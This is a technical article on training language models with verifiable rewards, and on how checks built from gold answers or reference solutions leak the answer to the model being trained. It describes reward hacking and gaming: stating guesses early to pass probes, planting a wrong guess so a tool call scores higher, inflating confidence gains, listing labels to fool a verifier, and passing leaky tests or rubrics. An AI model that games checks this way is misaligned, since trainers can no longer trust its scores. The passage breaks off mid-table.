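# How checks built from the correct answer leak it to the model being trained

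## Where the correct answer enters a training signal, and what counts as a leak

Developers teach language models mathematics, programming and other checkable skills by letting a model attempt many problems, scoring the attempts, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score compares the final result with a known correct answer. Many developers also score the intermediate work, for example by estimating how close a partial attempt is to a solution, answering a list of questions about its steps, or comparing it with a worked solution. The person or program producing these extra scores often has the correct answer, while the model in training does not. An answer leak occurs when such a score rewards or teaches behaviour that depends on the answer rather than on solving the problem. Training scores can then rise without a matching improvement on new problems, where nobody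 supplies an answer.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Suppose a model is asked how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 6 or by 9. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 11 multiples of 9, and 5 numbers (the multiples of 18) are multiples of both, so the answer is 16 + 11 − 5 = 22. Trainers call this the gold answer. They may also have a reference solution, which is the whole calculation written out.

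A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token at each step. In reinforcement learning, the model's rule for assigning these probabilities is called the policy, and one complete attempt sampled from it is called a rollout. An automatic checker, the verifier, gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier may compare the final answer with the correct one for mathematics, or run tests for code. Training that raises the average of these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

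The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the core of the update in the form of REINFORCE, an old algorithm that has come back into use for language models:

change to the policy ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(rollout | problem)

Here R is the reward and b is a baseline, roughly the reward expected on that problem. The last term is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the rollout more likely. The difference R − b is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

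Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline by repetition. The policy attempts the same problem G times, and the average reward of the group stands in for the expected reward. Rollout number i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the counting problem reach 22, and that the other six answer 27 because they forget to subtract the overlap. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Some variants leave out the division by σ, which gives +0.75 and −0.25.

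The model learns by imitating successes and moving away from failures, so a group of eight attempts must include some of each. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update scales exactly with σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is therefore strongest when the group is evenly split and zero when every attempt gets the same reward.

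### Why trainers add further checks

Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time, so the hard problems, from which it has the most to learn, often provide no training signal.

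Even a mixed group gives only a coarse signal, because basic GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout. If a rollout correctly finds 16, 11 and 5 but then adds all three, training lowers the probability of its correct steps as well as the wrong one. Another rollout might miscount the multiples of 6 as 17 and the multiples of 9 as 10, then subtract 5 and get 22 because the two errors cancel. Training would then raise the probability of every token in it, including the miscounts.

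Longer rollouts make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions caused a result), gives lengths of about 500 tokens for easy school mathematics and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely pass 100,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at the third turn makes the rollout fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

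The final verdict alone can provide finer-grained credit. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model locate the first faulty step in a failed rollout, go back to that point and write several new endings. Only the final answers earn rewards, but differences in reward among the endings reflect what the model wrote after the reset. The method takes extra sampling and depends on how well the model finds its own mistakes.

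The alternative is an auxiliary check, a score that adds something to the final verdict. *DeepSeekMath* already tested a separate model that scores each reasoning step, and found that it worked better than a reward at the end only. Anything that scores unfinished work needs some idea of where the work ought to be heading, and the gold answer is an obvious place to get it. In the counting problem, five kinds of check could use the 22 as follows:

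- A probe interrupts the rollout after the 16 multiples of 6, forces an early answer, and rewards the step if 22 has become more likely.
- The writer of a sub-question works backwards from 16 + 11 − 5 = 22, asks how many of the numbers are divisible by 18, and marks the reply against 5.
- A rewritten solution comes from a model that has the 22 in its prompt and composes a derivation ending there, which the policy then learns to imitate.
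- A critic with the 22 in its input reads a partial rollout and predicts its reward, and the trainers subtract that prediction from the reward the rollout finally earns.
- A teacher, here a copy of the policy with "the answer is 22" in its prompt, assigns its own probabilities at each token of the rollout, and training pulls the policy's probabilities toward them.

### Privileged information

In all five cases the 22 is privileged information, meaning that it is available during training but not when the model is in use. Vapnik and Vashist (2009) named this kind of training "learning using privileged information" in *A new learning paradigm*. In ordinary supervised learning, a program receives pairs (x, y), where x is a description and y is its correct label, and looks for a rule that predicts y from x. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) replace the pairs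 with triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is something a teacher adds about the example. The finished rule still has to work from x alone.

One of their examples is predicting the outcome of an operation from what doctors know beforehand. Records of past patients also describe complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks. Doctors don't have these facts about a new patient before the operation, but the facts from past patients can help in finding a better rule for predicting the outcome. In another example, each biopsy image used in training comes with a pathologist's written report, and the rule must later classify images without a report.

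When no rule classifies every training example correctly, the theory predicts learning so slow that 100,000 examples give only the precision that 320 would give if such a rule existed. Vapnik and Izmailov show that an ideal teacher, who could state how far each example departs from the best rule, would restore the faster rate. They add that real teachers do not know these distances and can only supply information that helps to estimate them.

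*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), which Vapnik co-wrote, connected this work with distillation, or training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. The answer-holding teacher in the list above combines the two. In language-model training, however, the privileged information is often the label itself or a solution that contains it, whereas in the original setting the pathologist's report was separate from the diagnosis.

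*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-teaching methods, takes from robotics a criterion for when such help is safe. The student must be able to reconstruct the privileged information from what it will have in use. For example, a car with only a camera can learn from a driving program that had the exact layout of the scene, because the image shows much the same thing. By that criterion, the overlap of 5 is safe to teach once the policy has listed the multiples of 18, but the 22 is not safe at the first token of the rollout, before the policy has counted anything.

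### What counts as a leak

Statisticians and engineers already use the word leakage. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) repeats a standard definition, in which a model gets information about its target that it could not legitimately have when making a real prediction. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes a typical case, in which an input reveals the target during training but is missing at deployment, so the model looks accurate in testing and then fails in use.

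An answer leak has the same cause, but the answer reaches the policy differently. The policy doesn't have to receive the 22 as an input, because the number affects the rewards and training targets used to update its parameters. A search of the policy's prompts for forbidden material can therefore find nothing while the leak continues.

People often confuse three practices, only some of which involve a leak. Comparing a finished output with the gold answer is legitimate. The verifier needs the correct answer, 22, to mark the output, but the policy has to produce its own number first. Sometimes a rollout earns a reward because its errors cancel out, as in the one that miscounted twice. Errors seldom cancel again on the next problem, and sound counting earns more reward over many problems.

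An output that passes a check without solving the problem is a different matter. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes whether the verifier accepts a response from whether the response is correct, and points out that RLVR maximizes only the probability of acceptance. Incorrect responses that the verifier accepts leave room for reward hacking, which *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes as behaviour that diverges from the intended objective because training optimizes a proxy for it.

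*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking without an answer leak. The task was to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR instead listed the label of each train, and the verifier accepted the lists because it checked only whether the labels were correct. The shortcut appeared in GPT-5 and Olmo3 but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which had no RLVR training, and it became more frequent as the tasks got harder. A leak occurs when a check is easy to pass because it contains material from the gold answer. Suppose a sub-question for the counting problem reads: "The two lists hold 27 entries, 5 of them duplicates. How many different numbers are there?" The policy can earn the reward by subtracting 5 from 27, without practicing the skill in question, which is noticing and counting the overlap.

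In the remaining case there is no check to pass, but the training target itself may depend on something the policy cannot see. A teacher with the answer 22 in its prompt can reasonably favour writing "22" at once. The policy then learns to match that confidence from the problem alone, before it has done any work to justify it. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that no amount of training can close the gap this mismatch leaves. They also show a model trained this way answering a question about sample means by referring to what "the reference solution" said, although its input contained no reference solution.

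The presence of the answer somewhere in the training system is therefore a poor test for a leak. A critic can have the 22 in its input without doing this damage, because it sets no target for the policy to copy. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that under certain conditions a critic with a fixed reference answer leaves the average direction of the update unchanged.

### How much a signal depends on the answer

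Information theory offers a way to put a number on the dependence, the conditional mutual information:

I(signal; answer | problem) = H(answer | problem) − H(answer | problem, signal)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who has already read the problem. It is zero if the signal's distribution would be the same whatever the answer was.

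A solver that gives equal probability to 17, 22, 27 and 32 has 2 bits of uncertainty about the answer. A signal that states the answer removes both bits. An ordinary grader marking a rollout that ends in one of the four numbers removes about 0.81 bits on average, because "right" settles the question and "wrong" leaves three candidates. A grader should convey some information about the answer. If its verdicts had no mutual information with the answer, it would be just as likely to accept a wrong rollout as a right one.

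So the value, whether positive or zero, does not show whether a signal is harmful. A bonus for long replies has a value of zero because it is independent of the answer, but a policy can still collect it by padding. The measure helps find where the answer enters a signal, but whether the policy learns a shortcut depends on what it has to do to earn the reward or match the target.

Mutual information also cannot detect a leak when the problem fully determines the answer, as in the question about multiples of 6 and 9. H(answer | problem) is then zero, so the mutual information is zero for any signal, even one that prints the 22. This happens because Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's sense, the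 messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. The paper instead defines uncertainty by the best predictions available within a limited family of predictors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) continues in this direction by dividing what a time-limited observer finds in data into structure and apparent randomness.

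Yang and colleagues handle the difficulty similarly. They treat the reference solution as uncertain because the student can neither observe it nor derive it with certainty from the problem. A full worked solution is also uncertain because a problem usually has several valid derivations, and the problem alone doesn't determine which one the trainers have. The uncertainty of a bare final answer depends entirely on how reliably the student can solve the problem. Seeing the answer 22 gives a policy 2 bits of information if it was equally likely to output any of four numbers, including 22, and no information if it already counts correctly every time.

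## Probing partial reasoning for the answer

The most direct way to score unfinished work is to make the model answer early and check the answer. This kind of answer probe works at any point in a rollout, needs no second model, and uses the same checker as final answers. Unlike a sub-question written from a reference solution, it needs only the gold answer. But the policy writes the text from which the probe draws its answer, so text that merely contains the right number can score as well as text that derives it.

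### How a probe works

Suppose a rollout on the counting problem has reached the sentence "There are 16 multiples of 6 below 100." The trainers make a copy of the text and do the following:

1. They cut the copy off after that sentence.
2. They append an answer header, which is a fixed phrase such as "So the final answer is", or the marker that closes the reasoning and opens the answer.
3. They let the policy continue for a few tokens, taking the most probable token each time. Say it writes "27".
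4. The checker compares 27 with the gold answer, 22, and returns "wrong".

The original rollout continues unchanged. If a second probe, run after the policy has counted the overlap, returns 22, the trainers can credit the steps between the two probes.

The forced answer depends partly on which words the text contains, not just on its argument. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave models a fixed piece of reasoning and asked for the answer. Across 1,500 questions in one setting, accuracy was 49.9% with no reasoning and 84.2% with the full text. Shuffling the sentences barely lowered accuracy (83.5%), and even with every word in random order, the models got 69.6% right. More than half of the benefit therefore came from the choice of words alone.

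The models were not simply copying a stated answer, since deleting the sentences that declared one made little or no difference. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the models chose the wrong option only about 6–8% of the time. However, nobody had trained the writers of this reasoning to make a probe succeed.

### Rewarding the probability of the answer

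A right-or-wrong probe gives the same score to a policy that nearly has the answer and to one that has no idea. Trainers can get a finer score by skipping the forced answer and computing how probable the gold answer would have been. Let q be the problem, h₁…h_k the reasoning steps so far, and a*₁…a*_L the tokens of the gold answer. The log-probability after step k is

ℓ_k = Σ log π(a*_l | q, h₁…h_k, header, a*₁…a*_{l−1}), summed over l = 1…L

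The policy π can compute this in a single pass. Because of the last term in the condition, the policy predicts each token of the gold answer given the earlier gold tokens.

Several methods compute such a score once per rollout, at the end of the reasoning. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the gold tokens instead of multiplying them, because a product is too sensitive to small differences in wording. For example, if the probability of the first of three tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the product rises fivefold. But the average can overstate how likely the policy is to produce the answer. Token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.54, although the policy would produce the whole answer only 0.6% of the time. The second and third tokens get high probabilities because the correct first token is already in place.

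Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the gold answer gets with no reasoning, and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. This removes credit for answers that were easy to guess from the question, but a rollout can still earn credit by stating the answer in its reasoning, because the subtracted score is the same for every rollout on a problem. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for training with a rule-based verifier.

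*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the log-probability instead. Replacing a right-or-wrong reward with this one raised average accuracy on general-knowledge benchmarks from 34.6% to 36.4%, but left mathematics and science at 31.5%. The full method does better on both with the help of token weights from a copy of the policy that has the answer in its prompt, so it is partly a teacher method.

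Whether the reward is the correct answer's probability or the logarithm of that probability affects what a policy can gain by hedging. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that the probability equals the average right-or-wrong reward over sampled answers. It therefore rewards the same behaviour as the verifier, with less noise, when used at the end of the reasoning. The logarithm adds a heavy penalty for being confidently wrong.

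One hypothetical policy for the counting problem reasons its way to 22 in 60% of rollouts, which gives 22 a probability of 0.99, and to some other number in the rest, which gives 22 a probability of 0.001. A second does no counting and always writes "17, 22, 27 or 32", which gives 22 a probability of 0.25. The average probability is higher for the first policy (0.59 against 0.25), but the average log-probability is higher for the second (−1.39 against −2.77), so the log reward favours the second policy.

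Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured a milder form of this spreading. On the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with log-probability rewards got 56.8% right when it always took the most probable token, slightly better than the 55.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it got 44.2%, compared with 55.4% from ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute this drop to log-probability training leaving some probability on every plausible answer.

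On a set of long written proofs, the models learned almost nothing when the reward was the plain probability of the reference answer, because the chance of reproducing a whole proof word for word is close to zero. They did learn from the log-probability reward, but a Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, counting formatting, and the trained model matched one that had only learned to imitate the proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with a higher log-probability in the untrained models, which would explain why the reasoning first got shorter. They can't fully explain why it never grew back.

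Their training update also contains a second term that directly raises the probability of the reference answer. This is ordinary imitation, and it trains the policy on the answer even if the reasoning is useless. Piao and Park treat the score as a fixed number when they compute the update, so their method has no such term.

### Writing the answer early

The problem gets worse when trainers probe in the middle of a rollout and add up the scores. Suppose there are three probes, and each gives 1 point for a right answer. A rollout that counts the multiples and finds the overlap before reaching 22 might pass only the last probe. A rollout that starts with "The answer should be 22" and then does the same counting can pass all three, because the policy copies the number after each header.

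The policy isn't given the gold answer, so the 22 has to come from a guess or from computation that it hasn't written out. Training then reinforces the guesses that happened to match. The policy learns to state an answer first, but on a new problem that answer may be wrong, and the reasoning that follows may only repeat it. If the same problem appears many times, the policy can also memorize which answer is rewarded.

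With a probability-based probe, the policy can raise its score without a good guess. Suppose 22 has a probability of 1/16 before any reasoning. Writing "The answer is 17, 22, 27 or 32" might raise it to 1/4, a gain of 2 bits, without counting anything. A list of plausible numbers is easy to produce for almost any problem.

### Subtracting one probe from another

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a probe reward to resist this exploit. They were training a model to answer questions about images by reasoning about the image, writing a short program that crops or enlarges part of it, examining the result and reasoning further before answering. A crop can reveal a detail the model missed, change nothing, or turn a right answer into a wrong one. A reward for the final answer alone does not distinguish these cases.

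Their method places two probes in each rollout. The tool-off probe comes after the first stretch of reasoning, before the program runs, and produces an answer a₁. The tool-on probe comes after the model has examined the tool's output and reasoned about it, and produces a₂. The checker scores each answer r = +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if there is no readable answer. The value of the tool call is the difference:

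Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁)

A call scores 2 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −2 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if it changes nothing.

The defence against early answers is a short proof. Suppose some change to the early reasoning adds the same amount δ to both scores. Then

(r(a₂) + δ) − (r(a₁) + δ) = r(a₂) − r(a₁) = Δ

so the change earns nothing. In particular, if the early reasoning contains an answer that both probes copy, then a₁ = a₂ and Δ = 0. To see this on the counting problem, imagine that the tool is a program that lists the numbers. A rollout that writes "22" before running it gets r(a₁) = r(a₂) = 1 and Δ = 0. Under a reward that adds the probes, the same rollout gets 2.

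Training normalizes Δ within each group of eight rollouts, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards, and weights it at 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer. Feng and colleagues also use Δ to decide which tokens receive the final-answer advantage. If the early answer was already right and the call changed nothing, only the reasoning before the call receives the advantage. If the call spoiled a right answer, only the code and the reasoning after the call receive it. If the call was useful, the whole rollout receives it.

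The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier agent of its type. Feng and colleagues then removed one part at a time and tested on five of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.0% |
| Probe scores added instead of subtracted | 67.5% |
| Final-answer advantage given to every token | 70.0% |

During training, the additive version's accuracy reward rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below that of plain GRPO, which had no probes. The full method ended with the highest reward. The additive version also lost entropy fastest, meaning its outputs became less varied, and produced the longest replies.

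Feng and colleagues attribute the early rise to probe hacking, in which the policy collects reward by writing its answer early. The curves are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it. The plotted accuracy reward scores the final answer, and a policy cannot raise it just by getting a probe to copy an early guess. Rewarding correctness at three points instead of one may instead have sped up learning at first and then narrowed the policy's exploration too soon. Counting how often the rollouts stated an answer before the tool call would help distinguish the two explanations. The ablation more strongly supports the practical point that subtracting the probes worked better than adding them.

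### A wrong guess before the tool call

The proof covers changes that move both scores together. A policy can also lower the first score and leave the second alone.

A policy that can solve the counting problem without the tool gets Δ = 0 if it writes "22", runs the program and answers 22. If it instead writes "This looks like 27", runs the program and answers 22, then r(a₁) = −1, r(a₂) = +1 and Δ = 2. The final answer is the same in both cases, and the policy didn't need the tool for either. Subtracting the probes therefore replaces the reward for disclosing an answer early with a reward for withholding it.

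The rest of the method leaves this reward in place. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group end in 22 and follow the required format, four of them after a wrong guess and four after a right one. The final-answer rewards are identical, so they give no advantage to any rollout. Δ is 2 for the rollouts with a wrong guess and 0 for the others, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. The rollouts with a wrong guess therefore get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, each multiplied by the weight of 0.15. When Δ is zero or positive, this advantage applies to every token, including the ones that spell out "27", so training would make the wrong guess more likely. Feng and colleagues removed problems that their starting model already solved in all eight attempts, but an improving policy will produce such groups again.

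Their appendix does not discuss this case. It says that the only way to earn a positive Δ is to make the answer right after the call when it was not right before. This is correct, but the policy controls the answer both before and after the call. The appendix also compares the two probes to the outcomes of a treatment applied to a fixed starting state, whereas here the policy writes the starting state. It explicitly assumes "faithful probing", which requires the forced answer to be the one the model would commit to from the given context. A probe that returns 27 when the context contains "This looks like 27" satisfies this assumption.

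The policy could also make the first probe wrong without stating a false answer, by cutting its early reasoning short, which would give the tool more to fix. The published results offer some evidence against a large effect. Replies became shorter during training, from about 720 to 640 in length, and the finished model answered faster than its competitors, which Feng and colleagues attribute to fewer tool calls. A policy that was creating errors for its tools to fix would more likely call them more often. But replies would also get shorter if the policy skipped reasoning before the call. Plotting the accuracy of the tool-off probe over training would show whether the policy withholds reasoning, since withholding would lower that accuracy while the final accuracy held steady.

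### When differences leave the best policy unchanged

Subtracting scores has a well-known justification in reinforcement learning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Let Φ(s), called the potential, be any number attached to a state s, such as an estimate of how close s is to the goal. Each time the learner moves from s to s′, the trainers add

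F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. If the potential of the final state is zero, these additions leave the best policies unchanged. With γ = 1 the reason is easy to see, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum over an episode is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and nothing the learner does can change that.

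Feng and colleagues restate the theorem and apply it to Δ, with the probe's score as the potential. Some of the conditions hold. Δ has the form of a potential difference with γ = 1, and for a fixed set of model parameters the score depends only on the text so far. But a complete set of shaping rewards for their rollouts would have three terms:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [0 − Φ(s₂)]

Here s₀ is the problem alone, s₁ comes after the early reasoning, and s₂ comes after the tool call and the reasoning that follows it. TACO keeps only the middle term.

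The missing first term would have removed the advantage of writing the wrong guess first. Suppose a probe on the bare problem returns 27, so that Φ(s₀) = −1. The policy that works out 22 before the call gets +2, 0 and −1 for the three terms. The policy that writes 27 first gets 0, +2 and −1, so both total 1. Without the first and last terms, the policy that works out 22 gets 0 and the one that writes 27 gets 2.

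Adding just the first term would remove most of the incentive. The sum would then be Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), and Φ(s₀) is the same for every rollout on a problem, so only the correctness of the later answer would affect the total. But a useful tool call and a redundant one would then get the same score, so the trainers would have to credit each term to the segment that produced it.

TACO departs from the theorem in other ways. It normalizes Δ within the group, applies the result to the whole rollout instead of one step, and switches this part of the reward off when Δ is negative. The potential also changes as training updates the policy that answers the probes. Feng and colleagues say they use the theorem as a soundness argument, not as a guarantee for the full method.

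### Rewards for rising confidence

Other methods place a probe after every reasoning step and reward increases in the probability of the gold answer. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, define the gain of step k as

C_k = ℓ_k − ℓ_{k−1}

and use it in two ways. The sparse version gives each rollout a bonus equal to the share of its steps with a positive gain. The dense version credits each step with its own gain plus the discounted gains of all later steps. It then rescales these sums across the group so that the lowest gets 0 and the highest gets 1. This way the probe never penalizes a step. In a comparison, a version with penalties learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy.

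With no discounting, the dense sum for step k equals ℓ_T − ℓ_{k−1}, where T is the last step. Before rescaling, this resists the wrong-guess trick, because a sentence that lowers confidence earns no more after the later recovery than it would have earned without the drop. With a discount factor below 1, earlier gains count for more. Suppose confidence in 22 rises by 1, 1 and 2 bits over three steps. At γ = 0.9, the first step's sum is 1 + 0.9 + 1.62 = 3.52. If the first step states 22 and confidence rises by all 4 bits at once, its sum is 4.

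Yoon and colleagues support the method with a proof that uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the gain as

C_k = log [π(h_k | q, a*, h₁…h_{k−1}) / π(h_k | q, h₁…h_{k−1})]

The numerator is the probability that a model shown the gold answer would write the step, and the denominator is the probability without the answer. Averaged over the steps a model would write when shown the answer, the logarithm of this ratio is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is never negative. Good reasoning should therefore raise confidence in the gold answer on average, provided that a model shown the answer reasons soundly.

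The same formula describes the leak, because it gives the highest reward to steps that are much more likely from a writer who knows the answer than from one who doesn't. If the policy opens with "The answer is 22" once in 400 rollouts, but would do so once in 50 if it were shown the answer, that sentence gets a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A useful insight might get the same reward, and the formula does not distinguish the two. The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule across different prompts, which nothing in training enforces.

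On ordinary rollouts, rising confidence goes with better reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that confidence rose at a larger share of steps in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones. Among the correct rollouts, the share was larger where GPT-5 judged the logic sound. Training with the dense version raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five benchmarks from 49.6% to 52.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition set where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, or about four problems. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by a point or less.

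Any reward that counts rises more heavily than falls invites a policy to lower its confidence and raise it again. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this "pump-and-dump" and pays only for new highs. It keeps a running maximum h_k = max(h_{k−1}, ℓ_k), starting from the confidence before any reasoning, and gives step k the reward

g_k = max(0, ℓ_k − h_{k−1})

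The table below applies four ways of counting to three invented rollouts on the counting problem. Gains are in bits, and the probability of 22 starts at 1/16.

| Rollout | Probability of 22 | All changes | Rises only | New highs only | Share of rising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts directly | 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Guesses 27, retracts it, then counts | 1/16, 1/64, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
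| Lists four candidates, then settles on 27 | 1/16, 1/4, 1/64 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 2 |

Counting only new highs in confidence removes the gain from the retracted guess. But the third rollout still earns 2 bits for its list even though it ends with the wrong answer, because the rewards add up to the highest confidence reached anywhere in the rollout minus the starting confidence. A policy can therefore earn reward for mentioning 22 even if it then abandons that answer. Only the separate reward for the final answer discourages this. The method also gives less detailed credit than its step-by-step formula suggests, because training adds up the gains and applies the same advantage to every reasoning token.

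To check that confidence tracks progress, the paper estimated the true value of 225 intermediate states from 84 school mathematics problems, using 32 continuations per state. Confidence had a rank correlation of 0.62 with that value. The paper also compared ways to total the gains. New highs scored 0.671, the plain sum of all changes scored 0.670, and a sum that limited the penalty for falls scored 0.41. The first two are practically equal on ordinary reasoning, but the comparison does not test resistance to exploits, which would require rollouts from a policy trained against each reward.

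The accuracy gains are also hard to attribute to the reward. On one multiple-choice set, the full method reached 73%, compared with 62% for GRPO, but the full method also trained the model to imitate its own correct rollouts. Without that imitation, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.8% on MATH and from 13.3% to zero on the harder AIME 2025.

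## Questions, rubrics and tests written from a reference solution

Besides the gold answer that a probe uses, a reference solution contains intermediate results, which trainers can also turn into checks. They show the problem and its worked solution to a writer, usually another language model, and ask it for one of the following:

- sub-questions with short answers
- rubric criteria, which are statements about a response that a grading model marks as true or false
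- unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones
- reward code, which inspects the result of a task, such as a saved file, and returns a score

The writer doesn't have to solve the problem, so even a small model can write the checks. But it works from one particular solution, and features of that solution can end up in the checks whether or not they matter.

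### What a check can pick up from the solution

The counting problem has the reference solution 16 + 11 − 5 = 22. A second example is the coding task "Write a function `dedupe` that removes repeated items from a list." Its reference program goes through the list, records each item in a set called `seen`, and returns the items in order of first appearance. It turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [3, 1, 2].

The wording of a check can reveal its answer, as in the earlier sub-question that included the number of duplicates to subtract. In the coding task, a policy that can read the test for [3, 1, 3, 2] can return [3, 1, 2] for that input without handling any other input correctly. The policy can only exploit a check it sees, so a rubric criterion that only the grader reads can safely contain the number 22, just as the verifier does.

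A check can also look for a surface trace of the solution, such as the number 18 somewhere in the response or a variable called `seen` in the program. A broken program can pass the second check, and the correct one-line solution `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` fails it because it has no such variable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints some criteria of this kind from RubricHub, a large collection of generated rubrics. One rubric, for a question about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow (a partial dislocation in small children), requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the injury. A correct and helpful answer can fail such criteria. They may be traces of one reference response, or the writer may have wanted something easy to check.

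Some checks accept only the method used in the reference solution. In the counting problem, a solver could instead count the 16 multiples of 6 and add the 6 odd multiples of 9, which gives 16 + 6 = 22. A criterion that requires "finds the 5 numbers in both lists" rejects this solution. Similarly, a test that expects [3, 1, 2] rejects a program that returns [1, 2, 3], even though the task didn't mention order.

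Finally, the writer may leave out requirements it took for granted. The arithmetic in the reference solution is correct, so the writer may list only "counts the multiples of 6", "counts the multiples of 9" and "subtracts the overlap". A response that miscounts the multiples as 17 and 10 still meets all three criteria. Similarly, the reference version of `dedupe` leaves the original list unchanged, so the writer may not test for that, and a program that empties the list would pass.

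Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, deliberately rewarded closeness to a reference route. They trained models on questions that need several searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. A teacher model wrote a "golden" plan for each question in the form of a graph, with sub-goals as nodes and dependencies as links. One of the rewards for the policy's plan is

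R = exp(−d / (N + E))

where d is the smallest number of edits that turns the policy's graph into the golden one, and N and E are the numbers of nodes and links in the golden graph.

On the counting problem, a golden plan with three counts that feed one calculation has 4 nodes and 3 links. The plan for 16 + 6 has one fewer node and one fewer link, so d is 2 and R is 0.75. A second reward is the share of golden sub-answers that the policy reproduces. The 16 + 6 solution matches two of the four, 16 and 22, so it scores 0.5. It is correct but earns less than a copy of the teacher's plan.

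Luo and colleagues chose similarity scores so that different plans would still earn partial credit. They also faded these rewards out late in training, with the weight falling to one half after 90% of the steps. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 42.9 over five benchmarks, versus 37.5 for the best earlier method, and accuracy fell when they removed either of the plan rewards. When earlier models failed to find the answer, it was nearly always because they had no plan or didn't follow the one they had. Pushing such models toward one good plan may help more than it hurts.

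### Sub-questions and the unbroken run

*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses sub-questions to get a training signal from problems the policy rarely solves. For each of 1,024 hard competition problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the reference solution to write four questions of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. The policy receives all four at once and answers them in order in a single rollout, with tags around each answer.

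An answer to a sub-question earns credit only if it and all earlier answers are correct, so marks of (1,1,0,1) become (1,1,0,0). Jiang and colleagues added this rule because a policy could otherwise collect reward for later sub-questions without solving the earlier ones. The method then computes a separate GRPO advantage for each sub-question and applies it only to the tokens of that answer. In each group of eight rollouts, four answer the sub-questions and four attempt only the original problem, with ordinary GRPO rewards.

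Suppose the questions for the counting problem ask for the multiples of 6, the multiples of 9, the multiples of both, and the total. Four rollouts might score as follows:

| Rollout | Marks | Marks after the rule | Advantage on question 3 | Advantage on question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,1,1,1 | 1,1,1,1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
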